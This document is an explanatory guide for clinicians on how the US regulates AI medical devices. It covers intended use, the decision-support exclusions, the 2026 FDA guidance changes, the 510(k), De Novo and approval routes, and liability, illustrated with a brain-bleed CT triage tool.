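# Regulation of AI medical devices for clinicians: premarket review, liability and compliance

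## What an AI medical device is and who is responsible for what

An AI medical device is a product whose artificial intelligence (AI) software meets the legal definition of a medical device. Some are programs that run on an ordinary hospital server, and others are built into a scanner, heart monitor or endoscope. Companies use AI to speed up imaging, sort CT scans by urgency and detect possible heart arrhythmias, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these products under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which also covers pacemakers and tongue depressors and has no separate safety standard for AI.

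Several parties share responsibility for how such a device affects patients. The regulator decides whether the manufacturer may sell it. A hospital decides whether to buy it and how to connect it to its systems, a clinician decides what to do about its output, and a court may later have to decide who pays for an injury. In the United States, the federal government regulates devices, while the states handle medical licensing and most injury claims.

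### Devices, software and intended use

FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the statutory definition. An instrument, machine, implant or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. It is also a device if the maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body, provided it does not do so mainly through chemical action or by being metabolised, as a drug does. Because the definition depends on the maker's intended purpose, a simple program and a large neural network can both meet it. Congress has excluded some software functions, including certain programs that advise clinicians, and the next section sets out the tests for exclusion.

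*FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, gives the standard terms for the two forms of device software. Software as a medical device (SaMD) serves a medical purpose "without being part of a hardware medical device". Software in a medical device (SiMD) is integral to a piece of hardware. Of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, the consultancy Innolitics counted 63 as stand-alone software and 23 as AI inside imaging systems, sensors and other equipment.

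The same legal definition applies to stand-alone software and to AI built into a scanner, but hospitals acquire them differently. A hospital buys stand-alone software separately, often from a company that did not make its scanners, and the software has to work with images from whatever machines the hospital owns. Built-in AI comes with the scanner, and staff may use the scanner without knowing that it contains AI.

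Whether a product is a device depends on its purpose, which the law establishes through the concept of intended use. FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online questionnaire for developers, defines intended use as a product's general purpose, meaning the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Under the rule reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all be evidence of that intent, so a company cannot escape regulation simply by declaring that it had no medical purpose in mind.

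FDA training slides illustrate the point with nappies. Infant and adult nappies do the same physical job, but the slides describe the adult product as protecting the garments of an incontinent patient. Only the adult nappy is a device, because incontinence is a medical condition.

Intended use also covers the disease and the patients. In the talk accompanying those slides, FDA staff told developers to identify the condition their product addresses and to say whether it is for adults, children or both. The FDA calls this more specific statement the "indications for use". Clinicians can start there to find out what a device's evidence covers, because the manufacturer will have designed its testing around that condition and those patients.

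The FDA normally determines a new device's intended use during premarket review, based on the manufacturer's submission and especially the draft labelling, as FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) explains. Once the device is on sale, the agency may consider a much wider range of evidence. For instance, a salesperson who promotes an adult device for children can give it a new intended use that the FDA has never reviewed. However, under a 2021 amendment to the intended use rule, a firm's knowledge that health care providers use its device for something else does not by itself create a new intended use.

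### How many there are

The FDA publishes a list of AI devices authorised for sale. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology, 154 in cardiovascular medicine and 76 in neurology. The consultancy IntuitionLabs gives the same total in its guide, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), based on the list's 4 September update, in which the latest decision was dated 29 June. The Congressional Research Service's June figure of about 1,450 reflects an earlier version of the list. Authorisations have risen steeply, from 42 in the two decades to the end of 2015 to 335 in 2025 alone, according to IntuitionLabs.

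The FDA approves only the highest-risk devices. It clears most of the others and grants requests for certain new types. Journalists and vendors often call all of these devices "FDA-approved", but "authorised" is the word that covers them all. A later section describes the three routes.

The total is a minimum. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes its list as "not a comprehensive resource". The agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, so it can miss devices whose summaries don't use them. It also adds devices late. According to IntuitionLabs, the list held 691 devices on 19 October 2023, but the September 2026 version shows 807 decisions dated on or before that day.

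A product's absence from the list therefore does not mean that it lacks AI or that the FDA never authorised it. The FDA's separate databases of clearances, De Novo decisions and approvals are a better place to check a particular product, but they omit most of the lowest-risk devices and some moderate-risk ones, which manufacturers may legally sell without premarket review.

### An example: the brain-bleed tool

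Later sections return to one example, a tool that checks for bleeding in the brain. A patient has a CT scan of the head, and the scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive. The software receives a copy and calculates a score for how likely the images are to show a bleed. If the score passes a set threshold, the software flags the scan and moves it up the list of scans waiting for a radiologist. In this example, the manufacturer offers the tool for adults only, as stand-alone software.

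The FDA places products of this kind in a category called radiological computer aided triage and notification software. Software in this category may alert clinicians to a scan that seems urgent, but it may not mark a location on the image or remove any scan from the queue, and the radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way. A diagnostic product built on the same model would have a different intended use, and evidence that the tool sorts a queue well would not be enough to support that use.

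Two numbers describe how well the tool separates scans with a bleed from scans without one:

- Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the tool flags, or flagged bleeds ÷ all bleeds.
- Specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that the tool leaves unflagged, or unflagged normal scans ÷ all normal scans, where "normal" means only that there is no bleed.

Suppose the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, figures chosen for easy arithmetic. The table shows the results to expect in two places that each scan 1,000 adults.

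| | Emergency department | Outpatient clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 20 |
| Bleeds flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 2 |
| False flags | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are real bleeds | 67% | 27% |

The software is the same in both columns, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but two in three flags are correct in the emergency department, compared with just over one in four in the clinic. Bleeds are rarer in the clinic, so more of the scans are normal and false flags outnumber real ones. To judge how much weight a flag deserves, a radiologist needs to know how common bleeds are among the hospital's own patients, as well as the two published percentages.

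The manufacturer can lower the threshold so that the tool catches more bleeds, but the tool will then also raise more false flags. The radiologist will dismiss these, but each one still puts a scan ahead of other patients' scans, and some of those patients may have an urgent problem that the tool does not look for.

### The four actors

The law asks something different of each party. The regulator's task, in the FDA's own description, is to assure the safety, effectiveness and security of medical devices. It sorts devices into three classes by risk, reviews most of those in the upper two before sale and collects reports of harm afterwards. (The European Union and the United Kingdom divide this work differently, as a later section explains.)

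The manufacturer must get authorisation if the device's class requires it, register with the FDA, run a quality management system and report adverse events. If the product can connect to the internet, as the brain-bleed tool probably can, the manufacturer usually also needs a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses.

A hospital must take reasonable care in choosing, installing and maintaining its equipment and in organising the staff who use it. Federal rules also require it to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The clinician must treat each patient with the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the profession, whatever the software displays.

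### Sale, use and compensation

FDA authorisation allows a manufacturer to sell a device. It means that the agency has reviewed the device for its intended use and found that it meets the premarket requirements for its class. Whether a clinician should use the device on a particular patient and who pays if harm follows are separate questions, though people often confuse them with whether the device may be sold.

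The FDA makes that judgement about a population rather than an individual patient, largely from information that the manufacturer supplies, and before the device reaches most of the hospitals that will use it. The FDA also does not supervise doctors. The Act leaves practitioners free to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. For example, federal device law does not stop a radiologist from running the adult brain-bleed tool on the scan of a nine-year-old with a head injury. But the FDA has not reviewed the tool for children, so the radiologist would have to judge without that review whether its output means anything. FDA Law Blog, published by a law firm that advises device companies, describes the safety and effectiveness of devices as a responsibility that the agency and the medical profession share. Such a firm has an interest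 in leaving doctors wide latitude, but the statute supports it on this point.

Even within the intended use, authorisation may be little evidence that a device improves patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 of the devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. The search would miss tests that manufacturers ran privately and submitted to the FDA, so it does not show that the other devices went untested. Still, clinicians will rarely find published proof that a given device improves health.

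Compensation depends mainly on two areas of law. One is negligence, which is a failure to take the care that one person legally owes another, where that failure causes harm. In medicine, conduct is judged against the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances.

Product liability is a manufacturer's legal responsibility for the harm a defective product causes. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture, or the warnings and instructions. For some kinds of defect, the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

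A court can find negligence or a defect even if the FDA has authorised the device. The main exception is preemption, a US rule that lets federal device law block some state-law injury claims. It mainly applies to devices that have been through the FDA's most demanding review, and few AI devices have.

**Example – A missed bleed**

A 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department after a fall. The FDA has cleared the brain-bleed tool for patients like him, and the hospital has installed it correctly. The tool does not flag his scan, so it stays twelfth on the radiologist's list. The radiologist reaches it 90 minutes later and sees a bleed immediately, but the man has already lost consciousness.

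The miss does not make selling the tool unlawful, because the FDA cleared it knowing it would miss some bleeds. Whether the man has a claim depends on why he waited. If the hospital had cut its night staff on the assumption that unflagged scans could wait, he may have a negligence claim against the hospital. If the tool performs badly on images from that model of scanner and the manufacturer gave no warning, he may have a product liability claim. If everyone acted reasonably and his was one of the ten bleeds in a hundred that a tool with 90% sensitivity will miss, he may recover nothing.

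## Which software counts as a medical device

The brain-bleed tool is clearly a device because its maker offers it to help doctors find a disease. Other hospital software is harder to classify. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act narrowed the legal definition of a device by excluding some software functions. The definition applies to each function separately, so a single product can contain both device and non-device functions.

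### What the Cures Act excludes

Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a slide presentation by two FDA staff members, list the five exclusions. A software function is not a device if its maker intends it for:

- administrative support of a health care facility
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, with no link to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease
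- serving as an electronic patient record
- transferring, storing, converting or displaying data and results
- clinical decision support, if it meets four conditions.

Clinical decision support software gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations. Because it can directly influence treatment, Congress attached more conditions to it than to software that stores a record. The European Union uses a different rule, described in a later section, to decide which software counts as a medical device.

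### The four conditions for decision support

The FDA explains how it reads the conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for industry and its own staff. The software must meet all four:

1. Inputs: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
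2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendation: it supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Independent review: it enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

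The inputs condition keeps software that analyzes images and signals under the FDA, which has regulated such products for many years. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but the scan it describes is an image. A single laboratory glucose result is also information, whereas a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Hourly oxygen readings form a pattern too, though vital signs taken at separate appointments usually don't. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between medical information and patterns.

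The information condition limits the software to using material that a clinician can be expected to understand. Accepted sources must also support the material's relevance to the patient's care. A genetic variant with no established relevance to the recommendation would not qualify.

The recommendation condition requires software to advise professionals rather than direct them. The FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but treats a specific diagnosis or instruction as a substitute for the professional's judgement. Advice to patients or their carers fails this condition because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

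Independent review matters most, because the software is left unregulated on the grounds that a trained person will check each recommendation before acting on it. The FDA recommends that the maker state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software. The output should also identify any missing patient data. Makers may meet the independent review condition in other ways.

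Two examples in the guidance show how much a program's status as a device can depend on disclosure. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by the results of clinical studies. It can avoid being a device because it supplies the full studies and identifies those that best match the patient. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

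### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's earlier guidance, from September 2022, was stricter. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* notes that it omitted the leniency a previous draft had promised for some software that informed the care of non-serious conditions. The agency replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, then reissued the new text on 29 January with a minor correction. The statute did not change. The table draws on Gonzalez and Newberger's (2026) comparison of the old and new versions for FDA Law Blog, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

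| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score for a specific disease | A device | The same leniency can apply |
| Support for urgent decisions | A device, mainly under the recommendation condition | A device, under the independent-review condition |
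| Patient information the software may use | The kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Broader, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Explanation of the basis | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant details first |

The FDA's leniency towards single recommendations is called enforcement discretion, meaning that the agency chooses not to enforce requirements that still apply in law. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, and software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the second program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would still regulate it, because the clinician would have too little time to consider the basis of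 the prediction.

Developers cannot treat the policy as a permanent exemption, because the guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not create legally enforceable duties. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) notes that the FDA has not revised its interpretation of the statute, and warns companies to consider whether the policy will last across administrations. The guidance also does not explain how the FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one, according to an article in National Law Review.

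On the same day, FDA revised its policy on products such as fitness trackers. It had previously told the maker of WHOOP, a wearable, that estimating blood pressure was inherently associated with diagnosing disease, according to Gonzalez and Newberger. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a non-invasive wearable may estimate blood pressure, oxygen or glucose for wellness purposes if it does not diagnose a disease, guide treatment or replace an authorised device. The wearable may suggest that the user consult a professional, but it may not call a reading abnormal or name a disease.

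Under this policy, which is also non-binding, the FDA does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices. The guidance states that a product's inclusion under the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective. If a patient brings a doctor a month of blood pressure readings from a watch, the FDA may therefore not have reviewed the watch that produced them.

### Sorting five products

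The table applies the test to five products a clinician might encounter. The guidance settles the first two fairly directly, but it doesn't mention scribes or chatbots, so the last two answers are inferences from the statute and similar examples.

| Product | Likely US status | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CT triage tool for brain bleeds | Device | Nothing, while it analyses scans |
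| Sepsis risk score with an alert | Device | Possibly removing the alert and using the score only for decisions that can wait |
| Drug recommendation based on guidelines | Not a device | Analysing scans, advising patients or concealing its sources |
| Ambient scribe | Probably not a device | Adding its own diagnoses, or analysing the patient's voice |
| General chatbot that a doctor asks for a diagnosis | Unsettled | The company promoting it for diagnosis |

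The CT triage tool counts as a device because it analyses an image and so fails the inputs condition, and failing one condition is enough to make software a device. A tool that worked from the radiologist's report instead could still be a device. The guidance classes as a device any software that uses reported scan findings to advise whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist centre, because the decision is urgent.

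The guidance specifically mentions sepsis. Software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and alert a professional is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. If the software uses hourly vital signs, it probably also fails the inputs condition.

A sepsis score that alerts clinicians less is harder to classify. At an FDA town hall on 11 March, agency staff said that neither an alert nor use in intensive care automatically makes software a device (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). They also said that some predictions about the next 24 hours could meet the independent-review condition. A maker could therefore argue for enforcement discretion if its score used a few routine results and informed only decisions that could wait. That argument looks weak for sepsis because a patient can deteriorate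 within hours.

UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* argues that vendors of electronic health records can deploy AI tools with minimal oversight, while AI companies must go through FDA processes. It adds that dozens of sepsis models are on the market and that health systems cannot compare basic facts about them, such as which predictors they use. Clinicians cannot assume that the FDA has authorised the model behind a sepsis score in a patient's record.

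Suppose software compares the details of a patient diagnosed with high cholesterol against a current guideline and lists suitable drugs. It meets all four conditions if the doctor can see which guideline it used and how the patient matched. If only one drug is appropriate and the software names just that one, it counts as a device, but the FDA does not enforce its device requirements. The FDA has not reviewed the software in either case, so the practical result is the same for the prescribing doctor.

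An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check. This looks like record-keeping or administrative support, both of which the Cures Act excludes from the definition of a medical device. An error in the note, such as a wrong dose, can still harm someone, but whether software counts as a device depends more on its purpose than on the harm it might do.

If the scribe suggests a diagnosis that nobody mentioned in the room, however, that function is decision support and has to meet the four conditions. The nearest example in the guidance is software that summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a specific diagnosis for the radiologist to finalise, which falls under enforcement discretion. But staff at the FDA town hall said that software that uses characteristics of a patient's voice to make recommendations about mental health would probably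 fail both the inputs and the information conditions.

Whether the general chatbot counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. A company that sells an assistant for writing, coding and everyday questions can argue that the product has no medical purpose, even if a doctor types in a patient's symptoms. Promoting the same assistant to doctors as a diagnostic aid would be evidence of a medical purpose, and the four conditions would then apply. The chatbot might qualify for enforcement discretion when it suggests possible diagnoses from typed symptoms and laboratory values, since the guidance gives a similar program as an example. It would fail the inputs condition if the company intended it to interpret an uploaded scan, and the recommendation condition if the company offered it to patients for diagnosis.

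A company that sells a general product but also publicises how well it answers medical questions falls between those two cases. The FDA has not said exactly where general information ends and a medical purpose begins. In August 2026 it asked for public comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that "device" should not include tools outside the statutory definition. That is legally correct, but it does not help anyone decide which chatbots fall outside the definition.

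### Can a clinician really review the basis?

A doctor can check a guideline-based recommendation by finding the relevant rule in the guideline and seeing whether the patient fits it. A neural network that combines hundreds of variables has no such rule to check. The maker can disclose the training data and validation studies, which help a doctor judge how often the model is right for similar patients but do not explain why it produced a particular answer for this patient.

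The FDA appears to want at least part of that explanation. One of its examples is software that was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software is a device partly because the professional receives no information about the key variables behind its recommendations. Many models can supply a list of influential variables, but the list shows only which variables affected the score, and the doctor still has to decide whether they should have. A language model can also write out its reasons with references. The doctor can check the references, but the written reasons may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

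The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more of a "black box" software is to professionals, the more likely the FDA is to classify it as a device. Yet the 2026 guidance accepts a more general summary of the method than the 2022 version seemed to, and it lists AI techniques among the methods a maker might summarise. Staff at the FDA town hall said that large language models may meet the condition if they sufficiently enable independent review, but did not say what would be sufficient.

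How many opaque models can qualify therefore depends on what "basis" means. Few can if it means the model's own path to an answer, but many more can if it means enough evidence for a professional to reach an independent conclusion. The agency has not clearly chosen between these readings, and it does not recommend a particular way to test whether professionals can carry out the review. It may ask a maker for usability tests, but the maker is the first to judge its own product.

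The FDA is clearer about urgent decisions. It does not accept that a professional has time to review the basis of a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive task. It is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it, and believes this bias increases under time pressure. But the guidance sets no threshold in minutes or hours, and Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell from it how far ahead a risk score must predict to qualify for leniency.

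The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is, which is different from how busy the doctor is. A family doctor with ten minutes for each patient may have no time to read a validation study, even if the choice of drug could safely wait a week. Software for that doctor can still formally meet the condition. A later section describes experiments on automation bias, which test whether clinicians catch a machine's errors in practice.

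### The argument over the looser policy

Supporters of the change have a good point about single recommendations. Under the 2022 guidance, a developer whose software identified the one suitable antibiotic could more easily avoid device regulation by adding inferior alternatives, which would not have made the advice safer. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, also argued that it discouraged useful products by imposing conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software. They add that smaller, more cautious wellness companies suffered because they asked the agency for advice and learned that their products were devices, while large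 technology companies sold similar features.

The same two lawyers nevertheless question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They note that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly, and that the agency made substantial changes without first seeking public comment. Their doubts carry some weight because their firm advises the companies that stand to benefit from the changes.

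With less FDA review, more of the checking falls to hospitals. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one expert called local validation "nonnegotiable" and cited the Epic Sepsis Model as a case where a vendor's positive reports did not guarantee good performance in a hospital's own patients. In October 2025, three months before the FDA reduced its oversight, a report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* recommended expanded FDA oversight and better tools for measuring effectiveness in clinical settings, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*.

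The case for lenient regulation is strongest where a doctor can compare the software's recommendation with a published guideline. It is weaker for risk scores, because a doctor who reads that a patient has a 12% chance of a heart attack cannot tell from the patient's notes whether the true figure is 12% or 25%, and has to trust the score's validation.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

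Some hospitals, particularly academic medical centres, develop their own models. The definition of a device contains no general exception for software written by a hospital, so an in-house model that reads CT scans can count as a device, just as a commercial one can. It is less clear whether the hospital needs premarket authorisation. Premarket notification applies to devices entering commercial distribution, and a hospital that uses a model only on its own patients can argue that it is not distributing anything. That argument would be much harder to make if the hospital sold the model to another hospital.

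In a 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that Congress should create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, found support for the plan among the three experts it interviewed for its report *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three interviews are too few to indicate wider opinion.

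There is a practical case for treating these models differently, because a hospital can test its model on the patients it will serve and quickly withdraw it if it performs badly. But a faulty model is equally dangerous to a patient whoever built it, and a hospital that has spent years on a project may be a poor judge of the result. UC San Diego, itself an academic centre, favours a unified approach to health AI tools, whether they come from record vendors, AI companies or researchers. It was responding to the White House, not to Gottlieb, but a separate framework for academic centres would be hard to reconcile with its position.

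## How the FDA reviews a device before sale

How closely the FDA examines a device before sale depends on the device's risk class and on whether a similar device is already on the market. The FDA reviews most AI devices by comparing them with an earlier product.

### Risk classes and their controls

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sorts devices by the controls needed to give reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. FDA (2025) sets out the legal definitions in a notice about radiology software:

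- Class I: general controls are enough. They apply to every device and include truthful labelling as well as the registration, quality and reporting duties described earlier.
- Class II: general controls are not enough, but the FDA knows enough about this type of device to write special controls for it, such as performance standards or monitoring after sale.
- Class III: the FDA cannot tell whether general and special controls would be enough, and the device either supports life, matters greatly in preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. It needs premarket approval.

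People usually call classes I, II and III low, moderate and high risk, and most AI devices are in class II. The classes also reflect how much the FDA knows about a type of device. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) explains that a new type of device starts in class III automatically, however small its risk. It stays there until the FDA finds it equivalent to an existing device or puts it in a lower class.

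### 510(k): comparison with an earlier device

In a 510(k), the manufacturer sends the FDA a description of its device, the proposed labelling, test results and a comparison with a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market that does not need premarket approval. The FDA clears the new device if it finds the two substantially equivalent. Under the Act, they must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

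The maker of the brain-bleed tool described earlier would take this route. The FDA cleared a real product of the same kind, Scaida BrainCT-ICH from the Canadian company mlHealth 360, on 25 November 2025 (FDA, 2025). The company chose InferRead CT Stroke.AI, which the FDA had cleared in 2021, as its predicate.

The intended use was easy to match because both products analyse adult head CT scans taken without contrast dye and flag suspected bleeds to help radiologists decide which scans to read first. Neither offers a diagnosis. InferRead would not have served as a predicate if mlHealth 360 had wanted to sell software that rules out a bleed.

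Scaida's technology differs slightly from InferRead's in that it doesn't show the radiologist a preview of the scan. This raises no new kind of safety question, because the radiologist has to read the full scan anyway. Scaida also has no screen of its own. It sends its finding to another company's worklist program, and whether anyone sees the finding depends on how the hospital has set up that program.

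Performance testing then has to show that the new device works about as well as the old one. mlHealth 360 ran its software on 294 stored scans and compared the results with neuroradiologists' readings.

The device must also meet the special controls for its type. For triage software, the manufacturer must describe the algorithm and its limitations, set the test protocol in advance, and test the software on enough cases from important groups of patients and scanners to estimate performance in each. The labelling must list the intended patients, the compatible equipment and the situations in which the software may fail. The controls do not set a minimum sensitivity or specificity.

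Brainomix, a British company, had to explain a larger difference from its predicate. Its software outlines and measures dense areas on a head CT, such as fresh blood, but the predicate also measures the brain's fluid-filled ventricles and any shift of the midline. Brainomix argued that leaving out those two measurements removed their risks and did not affect the remaining measurement. FDA (2026) cleared the product in June, together with a predetermined change control plan, which a later section explains. Because the software marks the image, it belongs to a different regulatory category from a triage tool and is subject to different rules, although a hospital might buy either one to help with brain bleeds.

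Clearance means the FDA found the device comparable to its predicate for the stated use. The agency does not assess whether the device is better than its competitors. In its letter to mlHealth 360, the FDA also warned that the decision did not mean the product complied with the Act's other requirements.

### De Novo: the first of its kind

A manufacturer whose new type of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate can send the FDA a De Novo request, with evidence about the device's benefits and risks and proposals for controlling the risks. The FDA grants the request if general controls, with or without special controls, would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. It then puts the device in class I or II and creates a new category that later devices can join through a 510(k). Manufacturers once had to submit a 510(k) and have it refused before they could make a De Novo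 request, but Congress added a direct procedure in 2012.

Viz.ai used the direct procedure for ContaCT, the first stroke triage tool of this kind. ContaCT checks a scan for a blockage in a large artery of the brain and, if it finds one, alerts a stroke specialist by phone notification, while the radiologist reads the scan as usual. Viz.ai applied on 29 September 2017 and the FDA granted the request on 13 February 2018.

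The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, describes a study of Viz.ai's software on 300 CT angiograms from two US sites. About half showed a blockage. The software had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. Viz.ai also compared notification times in the 44 correctly flagged cases with a recorded time. Specialists heard of a blockage after an average of 7 minutes with the software and 59 minutes with the usual process.

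Viz.ai did not test whether patients recovered better. The FDA inferred a benefit from published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives a patient about four extra days of healthy life. This inference is reasonable if the specialist acts on the alert and the hospital can treat the patient quickly. The agency acknowledged that the 44 cases might be a biased sample, but thought the time difference was too large for bias to explain.

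The FDA considered the risks small because the usual process continues alongside the software. If the software misses a blockage, the radiologist still reads the scan, so the agency concluded that the patient is no worse off than before. That is true only if the hospital keeps reading unflagged scans as promptly as before, and the FDA listed delays to other patients' scans among the risks.

A clinician can infer more about benefit and risk from a De Novo decision than from most 510(k) clearances, because the FDA had to assess evidence about the device itself. The FDA also writes and publishes its reasons for a De Novo decision, whereas the manufacturer writes the public summary of a 510(k).

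### PMA: approval on the device's own evidence

Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA). The manufacturer must submit clinical evidence, and the FDA judges whether that evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, without relying on its resemblance to another product. If the evidence is sufficient, the FDA approves the application, usually with conditions. For example, when the FDA approved SimpleScreen CRC, a blood test used to screen for colorectal cancer, it told the company to sell the test under the conditions listed in the approval letter.

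Changes to a device after premarket approval (PMA) generally need a PMA supplement, according to the Congressional Research Service. A PMA can also limit injured patients' claims against the manufacturer, as a later section explains.

Approval is the strongest of the three decisions, but like the others it covers only the stated use and patients.

### How one device became the predicate for others

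When the FDA announced the ContaCT decision in 2018, it said that later triage software with the same intended use in medical imaging could go through the 510(k) process. Aidoc, an Israeli company, used that process within six months. The clearance documents reproduced in Innolitics' *BriefCase* and *InferRead CT Stroke.AI* show the line of predicates from ContaCT to Scaida.

| Device | Authorised | Predicate | Looks for | Test scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
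|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT | February 2018 | None (De Novo) | Blocked artery | 300 | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| BriefCase | August 2018 | ContaCT | Bleed | 198 | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| InferRead | August 2021 | BriefCase | Bleed | 369 | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| Scaida | November 2025 | InferRead | Bleed | 294 | 86.7% | 88.7% |

Each company used its own scans, so the percentages do not rank the devices.

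The first step, from ContaCT to BriefCase, was the largest. BriefCase analyses a different kind of scan for a different condition, and alerts a radiologist instead of a stroke specialist. Its maker, Aidoc, called the difference in indications slight because both products flag urgent head scans and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. The FDA accepted that the two were substantially equivalent.

Under the 510(k) route, the FDA compares each device with its chosen predicate and does not have to compare it with the device that started the line. Small differences can therefore add up to a large one that nobody has reviewed as a whole, a problem critics call "predicate creep". If an early device had a weakness, its successors may share it and still count as equivalent.

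Defenders can reply that a 510(k) requires more than a comparison on paper. All four products had to meet the special controls for triage software, which stay just as strict as the chain of comparisons gets longer. Aidoc, Infervision (the maker of InferRead) and mlHealth 360 did not rely on ContaCT's accuracy. Each tested its own software on brain bleeds and aimed to show sensitivity and specificity above 80%.

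This addresses the concern about accuracy fairly well, although the 80% goal is not in the regulation. Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke* lists a sensitivity of only 48% for another triage product in one comparison, where the human readers' sensitivity was 27%.

The reply is weaker on benefit, because the research that persuaded the FDA that saving minutes helps patients was about reopening blocked arteries, which is not how doctors treat a bleed. Aidoc and Infervision did measure time. Aidoc's BriefCase sent its alerts after an average of 4.5 minutes, whereas radiologists had taken 73 minutes to open the same scans. But Aidoc's estimate of the time saved assumes that the radiologist acts on the alert at once. The public summary for Scaida includes no timing comparison.

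### "FDA approved" and "breakthrough"

Only a device with a PMA is "FDA approved". When the FDA announced its De Novo decision on ContaCT, for example, it wrote that it had "permitted marketing" of the product.

The clearance letter to mlHealth 360 refers to a rule on misbranding, under which a company may not use a 510(k) clearance to give the impression of official approval. A clinician who hears "FDA approved" from a salesperson can check by asking for the submission number. The prefix is K for a 510(k), DEN for a De Novo request and P for a PMA.

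Breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with FDA staff during development and priority review when it applies to sell the device. A company can request it for a device that might treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than existing options. The FDA decides based on what the device can reasonably be expected to do, often before the main studies are complete. The designation does not authorise sale, so the company still needs a clearance, a De Novo grant or a PMA.

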